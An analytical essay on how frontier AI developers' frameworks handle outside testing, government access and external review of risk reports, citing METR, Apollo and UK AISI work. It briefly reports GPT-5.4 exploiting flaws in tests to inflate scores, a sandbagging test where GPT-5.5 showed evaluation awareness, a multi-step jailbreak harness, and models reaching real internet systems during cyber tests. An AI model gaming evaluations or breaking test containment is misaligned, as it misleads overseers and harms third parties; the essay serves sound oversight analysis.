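OpenAI has good reasons for some of this secrecy. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or publish a working attack, and many companies would share nothing without a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has also approved substantial reports, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5, but these don't show whether it has refused or delayed others.

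Evaluators with deeper access don't necessarily have more freedom to publish. When METR and the non-profit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

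### The playbook of May 2026

OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) a day after the date of its governance framework. The playbook is mostly advice for evaluators. OpenAI asks them to state whether a test is meant to measure a model's full capability, the strength of its safeguards, or its performance relative to other models. It also asks them to describe the version they tested, the tools it had, the budget, and the checks they made for misleading results.

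Much of the playbook concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, and so can a small budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such results as lower bounds.

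Scores can also be too high. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate drops below a given level. GPT-5.4's horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests or their scoring. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

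OpenAI says that safeguard testers should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 came close to this. Its red-teamers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that carried a jailbreak from one step of a task to the next. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests in the test. However, OpenAI supplied those requests, so the test was demanding but covered only harms that the company had chosen.

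These examples are good reasons to give evaluators generous access. An evaluator with too small a budget may underestimate a model, and one who can't see its reasoning may misread the result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. Reassuringly, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo could report this only because it had access to the reasoning.

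OpenAI says that it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, and access to reasoning traces where they need them. METR and Apollo have had that access in evaluations since GPT-5. But OpenAI doesn't guarantee any of this to evaluators. The playbook sets no minimum budget or testing period, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to let evaluators publish. OpenAI also qualifies its list of what reports should include with "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". If the contract terms from 2025 still apply, OpenAI makes the final decision on confidentiality, and an evaluator could follow the playbook exactly and still need permission to publish the details it recommends.

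The playbook may be more useful as a draft for future standards than as a promise. OpenAI wants it to inform national and international evaluation standards. A standard that required enough budget and access to support the claim being tested would help evaluators in negotiations. For now, the playbook mainly raises expectations of what the evaluator will do.

### Can a company withdraw access?

In the summer of 2026, evaluators and developers reported that AI models had reached real systems on the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside testers. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models from 23 July. OpenAI continued its programme but set out to tighten it.

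Anthropic's clause on external evaluations allowed the company to halt them, because a company that promises outside tests "as appropriate" can decide that they are no longer appropriate. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to give evaluators notice, to say when testing will resume, or to delay a release that outsiders haven't been able to test. OpenAI could rely on "when available and feasible" in the same way, and its governance framework would not require it to justify a halt.

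Anthropic had a serious reason for the halt. Tests that spill over onto other people's computers can cause the harm they are meant to prevent, and continuing would have been reckless. The halt therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic treats outside testing lightly. But its policy would have permitted the same halt for a bad reason, such as an unwelcome result shortly before a launch.

In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests, and establish clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Three days later, in its announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it would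 work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model, and would give testing partners recommended security controls.

In the incidents that OpenAI described, the evaluators stopped the tests themselves. UK AISI shut down the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, and Irregular paused its own evaluations. This is some evidence that responsible evaluators can suspend tests without the developer cutting them off, although UK AISI detected the problem three days after its evaluation began.

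The new controls could affect the quality of the tests as well as their safety. UK AISI had given the models internet access to make conditions more like a real attack, and it had switched off classifiers to see what the models could do. Reviewing every such request more strictly may prevent an accident, but it also gives the developer another opportunity to refuse the conditions that make a test informative. The effect on test quality depends heavily on whether evaluators can challenge a refusal, and OpenAI didn't say in August that they could.

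A fair clause would have to allow suspensions. The binding clause sketched earlier does not, so a company faced with unsafe tests would have to either continue them or hold back its release. A simple emergency exception would let the company suspend a test immediately if it threatened outside systems, provided that it told the evaluator why and what would have to change before work resumed. The company would also have to hold any release that depended on the suspended test. That last condition would be burdensome, but without it a company could avoid an awkward evaluation by suspending it until after launch.

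The clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic on outside testing compare as follows.

| Text | Operative words | Condition | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), 2023: evaluations and safeguards | "will be audited" | Frequency set by the Safety Advisory Group, or on request from leadership or the board | Meaning of "independent", publication, effect of a bad finding |
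| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, 2025: capabilities | "will work with third-parties" | OpenAI deems deeper testing warranted; "when available and feasible" | Selection, access, length of testing, evaluator's right to publish |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, 2025: safeguards | "will work with third parties" | OpenAI deems stress testing warranted; high-quality testing is available | Selection, choice of attacks, evaluator's right to publish |
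| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026: capabilities and safeguards | "may solicit and obtain input" | None, because there is no duty | Whether any outside test happens |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 2026: capabilities and alignment | "will document" evaluations by external parties | "as appropriate" | Whether an outside test happens, its timing, evaluator's access |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 2026: safeguards | "will maintain or improve" protections that include bug bounties | "Specifics may change" if protections stay as robust | Scope and rules of the bounty, whether it continues |

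## What do the frameworks promise governments before a model is released?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't entitle any government to test a model before its release. Government institutes do much of the outside testing of frontier models, but they get pre-deployment access through separate, voluntary agreements with the companies. The public knows little about the terms of these agreements, and events in 2026 suggest that the access is less secure than it may look.

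### Notice, information, access and a say over release

At a minimum, a company can give a government notice, for example that a model has crossed a capability threshold or that a release is two weeks away. If the company also provides information, such as test results and plans for safeguards, officials can look for weaknesses in its reasoning. With access to the model, government staff can run their own tests. A government with a say over release can delay it, attach conditions to it or stop it.

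Each of these helps with a different kind of mistake. A company can only give notice of a danger it has recognised. Officials who see its test results may notice that a test was too easy, but they need access to the model to find out what a better test would have found. If a government finds something alarming but has no say over release, it can only try to persuade the company or use whatever other legal powers it has.

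A government also needs much more capacity to use pre-release access than to receive notice, because testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and sometimes security clearances.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise of notice

In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the baseline safeguards that applied to all its models at the time. This was a fairly firm promise, without a qualifier such as "where appropriate". Anthropic still decided what each model needed, but if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The government should therefore have heard about doubtful cases as well as clear ones.

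Anthropic set no deadline for notifying officials, so it could have notified them on the day of a release or later. It could also choose which agency to tell and how much to say, and it promised nothing to other governments.

Anthropic came closer to promising information in a footnote. It normally published summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model. If it instead continued training the model or deployed it only in a limited way, it said it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US agency. In another footnote, Anthropic said it planned to share its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, which it treated as sensitive, with bodies such as AI safety institutes. A government tester with the list would have known what Anthropic was looking for and might have spotted an omission.

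Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, no longer includes the promise of notice. Its governance section lists eight measures, among them internal reporting of breaches, protection for staff who raise safety concerns, and a yearly outside compliance review. None of them requires Anthropic to notify a government about a model or give a government access to it. Anthropic most likely removed the notice clause in version 3.0. Its changelog entries for later versions don't mention the change, and the entry for 3.0 only calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. The note on 3.0 that Anthropic posted on its policy page doesn't mention the clause either.

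Anthropic says that if its models become able to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most concerning routes to an attack, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share all this with policymakers. A health ministry could use this information to prepare, but wouldn't learn from it that a particular model was about to be released.

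The new version of Anthropic's policy is better for governments in one respect. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks of serious misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This is a firmer commitment than a footnote about what Anthropic will "likely" share with an agency, and everyone can read the analysis. However, it doesn't cover an internal model whose new risks are biological, and officials could probably learn more from a confidential briefing than from a public document. Anthropic also says it will address legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents, so some governments may be entitled to notice by law.

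Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it now suggests that third parties, possibly national regulators, should judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. This reason doesn't explain why it dropped the notice clause, because telling an agency about a new model hardly puts a company behind its rivals.

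A better explanation may be that the clause was becoming a formality. Anthropic now promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which are stronger than ASL-2, so the old clause would have required notice of every new model that needed those protections. Anthropic could have fixed this by requiring notice only at a higher level of danger.

### What OpenAI and Google offer governments

OpenAI's 2023 framework made a loose promise of government access, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 mentions governments mainly as a source of advice. When OpenAI assesses whether a new capability creates a risk of severe harm, it draws "where appropriate" on feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies, as well as from academics and industry bodies.

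Under this clause, OpenAI receives information from the government but doesn't promise to provide any, even though an agency would need to know something about a model to give useful feedback on it. OpenAI could satisfy the clause by reading an agency's published guidance.

The omission is most striking for nuclear weapons, because OpenAI in effect acknowledges that it can't do the whole assessment by itself. It says that the development of these weapons "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and undertakes to engage with national security stakeholders on how best to assess the risk, but it doesn't commit to giving anyone with the right clearance a model to test.

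OpenAI also has a procedure for reporting safety incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines. These reports reach a government after something has gone wrong, which may be too late to affect a release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further by loosely committing the company to inform governments. Version 3.1, which replaced the September 2025 edition in April 2026, covers models that reach a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for its main capability thresholds. If Google assesses that such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this will help make frontier AI safe. The information may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary material.

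Google judges all these conditions itself, and "aim to" commits it to little. The word "unmitigated" may matter even more. Google's framework allows general release of a model at a Critical Capability Level only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. By then, Google would presumably no longer consider the risk unmitigated, so this clause would give it no reason to tell anyone. The clause therefore seems to apply mainly to models that Google keeps in-house and to released models whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. Under it, a government might hear about a model that Google considers too dangerous to release, which would be valuable, but not about one that Google considers ready.

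Version 3.1 also introduced a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that fall short of severe. Google didn't extend the clause on informing governments to these levels, and the clause has barely changed since Google DeepMind (2025) described it that February. Elsewhere, the framework includes a typical consultative clause, which says Google "may engage" governments and other outsiders where appropriate to inform its practices.

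| Framework | What it offers a government | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | Notice that a model needs more than ASL-2 protections | No deadline; US government only |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025, footnote | Information on models without a public deployment | Anthropic "will likely" share it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Information on routes to new chemical or biological weapons | Not tied to the release of a model |
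| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), 2023 | Access for model releases | Amount of access unstated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | A chance to give feedback | "Where appropriate" |
| Google, version 3.1, 2026 | Information on a model with unmitigated, material risk | "Aim to"; Google decides whether the risk qualifies |

None of these texts gives a government a say over release.

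### What is known about the American agreements

The main US government tester, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives its newest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

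On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements give the government far more than any of the three companies' frameworks offers.

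It is much less clear whether developers must let CAISI test every new model. NIST writes that the agreements "enable" evaluation before release, which would be true whether testing is required or only allowed. It also writes that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with weaker safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes don't. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. But NIST doesn't say how many models the companies released without a test, and the count may include tests of models already on the market.

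The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period either. A few days might be enough to run a set of standard questions but not to build the tools for a realistic cyberattack. NIST also doesn't say who decides what to publish. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the model is unreleased or the test is classified, but if a developer can also block an embarrassing result on a released model, the public should know.

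NIST does not specify what happens after a bad result, but it says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can therefore presumably recommend a fix but not insist on one. The announcement mainly covers access, one of the nine matters that a clause on outside review can settle.

The terms can also change. NIST says it renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Even under a contract, the government and the company can agree to reduce the company's obligations.

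In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework may well settle some of these questions, but the White House had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell whether a company that claims to follow it does.

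### British access and American consent

UK AISI also tests under voluntary agreements with the major developers, which give it access to models before deployment. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cites press reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that became public the same month, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

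Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The letter doesn't prove that Anthropic was following a White House request, since the company could have had its own reasons for keeping a powerful model in one country. But if the press reports are right, British access depends on the American government as well as on the companies.

Whether withholding Mythos 5.1 broke an agreement depends on that agreement's exact terms. Anthropic's framework makes no promises to Britain, so withholding the model didn't break any. The old notice clause wouldn't have helped Britain either, because it covered only the US government. Google's wording is more useful to Britain, at least in principle, because "appropriate government authorities" can include foreign ones.

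Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He based this confidence on conversations and Britain's long relationship with the United States. Those may help a good deal in practice, but they are hard for anyone outside the two governments to verify.

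### What testing adds to paperwork

UK AISI's cyber evaluations offer the clearest case for giving governments access, because AISI used larger token budgets and jailbroke GPT-5.5. A government with only OpenAI's results would have had to trust the company to choose a large enough budget and a strong enough attack.

Governments can also help build tests that developers haven't seen. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale evaluated about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reports that the models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. The models also usually answered questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the questions had to be new to the models because models overfit to widely distributed tests.

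A government can test a public model without anyone's permission. But by then customers have had the chance to exploit any problem the government finds, and it can normally test only the version with safeguards.

It is much harder to show that government testing has changed a release decision. NIST doesn't name a model that a developer delayed or withheld because of a CAISI result. There may be some, because a developer that gets a confidential warning could quietly fix the model and release it a week later. OpenAI publishes UK AISI's findings, among other outside results, in its system cards, but an outsider still can't tell whether a developer acted on a finding.

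### Are voluntary agreements good enough?

Voluntary access let CAISI and the companies start work without waiting for a legislature, and NIST says they drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI. This was a strong argument for voluntary access in 2024, when governments had little experience of testing these models. It is a weaker argument against legislation now, since a law could guarantee access and still let CAISI choose the tests.

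Another argument is that governments have classified expertise that companies lack. OpenAI's own statement about nuclear weapons and CAISI's ability to test in classified settings both support this. But it is an argument for government testing, whether voluntary or compulsory. If only the government can assess a danger properly, a company's ability to decline the test is more worrying.

The best argument for voluntary testing is probably trust. Developers hand over unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and they might share less with a body that could fine them or block a product. Engineers may also be more willing to explain a model's weaknesses to people whose job is to help fix them. It is hard to know how much less candid developers would be under a legal duty. The EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over developers, may eventually provide some evidence.

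The main objection is that any of the parties involved can cause voluntary access to lapse. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in July 2026, and the White House reportedly intervened in British testing. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, one director of the American tester lasted only days in the spring of 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its assessments. Former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. Head Topics reposts news from elsewhere, so these details need some caution, but the problem is real. The public would learn very little from a company's full cooperation with a tester that has no permanent leader and publishes nothing.

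The centre's funding is a related problem. Head Topics puts its annual allocation at $10 million, well below what its British counterpart receives. Even if the centre had the right to test every model, it might be able to afford to test only some of them.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, calls for a durable federal framework and for a stronger CAISI as the US government's main institution for frontier AI safety. However, OpenAI's own governance framework, issued six days earlier, doesn't promise to let CAISI test every major model. OpenAI may reasonably want its competitors to carry the same burden, but if it thinks government testing should be permanent, it could commit to that in its own policy without a new law.

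The secrecy of the arrangements also makes trust harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that people are asked to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. A testing scheme whose rules the public can't read asks for similar faith. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September won't solve this because nothing in it legally compels them to change their behaviour, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out.

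Companies could fix part of the problem by changing their frameworks, without waiting for governments. A company could promise not to release a major model until a named institute has had the final version for 30 days or has declined to test it. Without the second condition, an understaffed institute or a government hostile to the company could block a release by doing nothing. The company could also promise to state in each system card which governments tested the model, which version they had and for how long. It could do this without revealing any classified findings, and the public would know from a sudden gap in the list that access had lapsed.

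## Who reviews the company's own assessment of risk?

An external reviewer checks whether the company's written risk assessment draws the right conclusion from test results, which a government may not know even after testing the model thoroughly.

Anthropic has the most detailed clause on this kind of review. In section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of its Risk Reports. That sentence alone commits Anthropic to little, since a company can work toward a practice for years, but the rest of the section requires Anthropic to arrange a review in two situations, sets standards for the reviewers and grants them considerable freedom to publish.

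### When a review is mandatory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review from at least one reviewer whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", meaning roughly double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

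A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The text seems to let the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who runs the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust make that judgement alone. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

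| | Significantly redacted | Not significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers a highly capable model** | Review mandatory | No review required |
| **Covers no highly capable model** | No review required | No review required |

The reasoning behind the top right cell is presumably that anyone can review a report that omits nothing important. That's partly true, but a volunteer can't question Anthropic's staff, and few people will work through a document like the Risk Report of August 2026, which is 186 pages long according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

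Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists its plans for models past the automated research threshold, including review of its Risk Reports by at least one "disinterested external party". The list doesn't mention redactions, but according to a footnote it only summarises commitments made in other sections, so it doesn't broaden the review requirement.

The bottom left cell is more worrying, because "highly capable" refers only to automated AI research. If Anthropic concluded that a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon, it would have good reason to redact the report heavily, since the details might help an attacker. The public then couldn't judge the argument, and Anthropic wouldn't automatically have to show the full version to an outside reviewer. Secrecy is probably easiest to justify in biology, so an outsider who can read the whole text would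 be especially useful there.

### What the Trust can ask for

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could fill that gap. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of the company's directors. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic has had to conduct an external review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Trust requests one. The Trust doesn't have to show that any model has crossed a threshold or that Anthropic has redacted anything.

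The Trust's ability to request a review is a power in Hohfeld's sense, because a request creates a duty that Anthropic didn't have before. A request is also the only way to start a review under section 3.6 without Anthropic first reaching a conclusion about its own models.

A review requested by the Trust may be "public or private", and the policy doesn't specify who chooses. A private review could help the trustees a great deal without informing anyone else. Anthropic doesn't have to announce that the Trust has asked for a review, so outsiders may not know whether it ever has. The trustees also depend largely on management for the information that might lead them to ask for one, although Anthropic must brief them regularly and give them each Risk Report along with the internal feedback on it.

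The board can also take the power away by approving a change to the policy. It has to do this "in consultation with" the Trust, so it must hear the trustees' objections but can overrule them. Directors might hesitate to do so because the Trust appoints some of them, but that protection comes from Anthropic's corporate structure, not section 3.6.

### Who qualifies, and what they see

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and, since version 3.2, get the Trust's approval. The trustees can therefore reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, though they can't appoint a replacement.

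Reviewers need significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, particularly with how such evaluations can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

The standard for commercial dependence is looser. Anthropic wants reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable team is one that relies entirely on further work with AI developers for its income and standing, so an organisation that got most of its income from them might pass. Even a non-profit that takes no fees can need a developer's goodwill, because it can't do its most important work without access.

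At least one reviewer must see each section of the report, and Anthropic may divide the sections among specialists. It can withhold material from reviewers only to comply with legal prohibitions or to preserve its legal rights, and it says that sensitivity alone isn't reason enough. Reviewers therefore get generous access to the document, but their access to the evidence behind it is much less certain. Anthropic only "expects" to spend some time on follow-up questions and doesn't promise reviewers data, interviews or the use of a model. From the report, a reviewer could find a gap in the reasoning but would have trouble discovering that a reported test score was wrong.

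The reviewer has to judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is strong, and identify where they disagree with its main claims and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They must also assess the redactions, including whether any of the removed material bears on their disagreements. This is useful because a reader who learns that a reviewer's main objection rests on redacted evidence knows to trust the public version less.

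Anthropic asks for a public written report. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise they "will not be restricted in what they can publish" and may criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review. This is an advance on the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, none of which offered it.

The confidentiality exception could still let Anthropic withhold a good deal from reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with AI companies' past dealings with evaluators, who told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for settling disputes over whether to share such information. It also does not require Anthropic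 to respond to a review or change anything because of it.

### Comment on day 37

The order of the process also limits what a review can achieve. Anthropic's staff draft the Risk Report and collect internal feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with any plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they promptly share it with the board and the Trust.

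Anthropic must send the report to the external reviewer within seven days of the board and the Trust receiving it. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receipt, so the decision may be more than five weeks old when the comments arrive. They could also come later without anyone breaking a promise, because the 30-day deadline is only a request. The public models in the report will have been available for even longer, because a Risk Report covers models that customers could already use on its coverage date.

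After a late review, Anthropic can still fix a safeguard that is in use, withdraw a model or write a better report next time. But people find it harder to reverse a decision than to postpone one, particularly when customers already depend on the product.

Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing the full review before the board and the Trust look at the report, and that it "may require this later". This would matter most when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, because the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, and they might refuse after reading a critical review. In ordinary cases the chief executive could still decide first, but he receives "any available external feedback" with the draft, so an early enough review could reach him too.

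### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments at least five times, starting before the policy provided for such reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later take on.

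Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR had no financial relationship with the company and could request information directly from many parts of it. METR disagreed on some details but agreed that the report had shown the risk to be very low. A separate team inside Anthropic had the same information and also accepted the conclusion, but disputed some of the framing. Anthropic released both reviews with the report.

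The next case was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version and other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March, which METR reviewed separately. METR published both reviews on 12 March, with an appendix on how they differed, and said it expected the public report to change along the lines of the revised version. It promised another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinions.

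This sequence suggests that METR's comments helped change the report, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for revising it. It also shows why reviewers should record which draft they read. If Anthropic had corrected the public text without saying so, readers could have seen METR's criticisms and found nothing in the report that matched them.

On 8 May METR published its first review of a Risk Report under version 3 of the policy. The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR had access to non-public material, including some left over from an earlier review, and updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. Even so, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report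 did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR could have reached that verdict and still believed that the risk was low, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But the verdict is serious for a company that relies on such arguments to justify its decisions. More testing of Claude might never have exposed the flaw in the argument. Under the policy, the verdict had no automatic consequence.

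METR reviewed two chapters of the August Risk Report separately. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but can hardly count as independent when the question is whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

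METR published its review of this chapter on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

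The review of the chapter on automated research followed on 5 November and went much deeper. It was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

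The chapter on chemical and biological weapons went for review to SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report. CNA reports that SecureBio was still working on its new review in mid-October.

These reviews were slow by the policy's standard. Even if the board received the August report on the last day of that month, METR's two reviews appeared 50 and 66 days later. The November review judged models as they were almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had since published a system card for a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. Taking the time to be thorough probably improved the November review, but a review that takes this long can inform only the next decision, not the one the report was meant to justify.

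Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's larger study in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

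One good reason for Anthropic's redactions is that publishing exactly what was speeding up its research might have hastened the danger METR was warning about. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and adds that they included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems.) The public has to take those findings largely on trust, though it can rely on METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

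### Has Anthropic ever owed anyone a review?

By Anthropic's own assessment, external review doesn't seem to have been mandatory so far. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate even entry-level AI research, a much lower bar than replacing its whole research staff. The August report came closer. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, it showed capabilities growing at an increasing rate, but not fast enough to count as a doubling under the policy. Without a highly capable model, even heavy redactions to either report would not have triggered the review requirement.

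METR's November review casts doubt on that determination. Version 3.4 contains only one threshold for automated research, so METR's "early warning threshold" is presumably the one that qualifies a model as highly capable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as thezvi reports.

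METR's central estimate, also reported by thezvi, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. The threshold is roughly a doubling, so this evidence doesn't settle whether it was met. That also depends on how much AI was already contributing during the earlier period.

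Anthropic resolves that uncertainty itself. Under its policy, a model is highly capable "if we conclude" that it has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion can't trigger a mandatory review. Review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which is the one an outsider would be most useful for checking. If Anthropic wrongly decides that its models fall short of the threshold, the review that might have exposed the mistake is never required.

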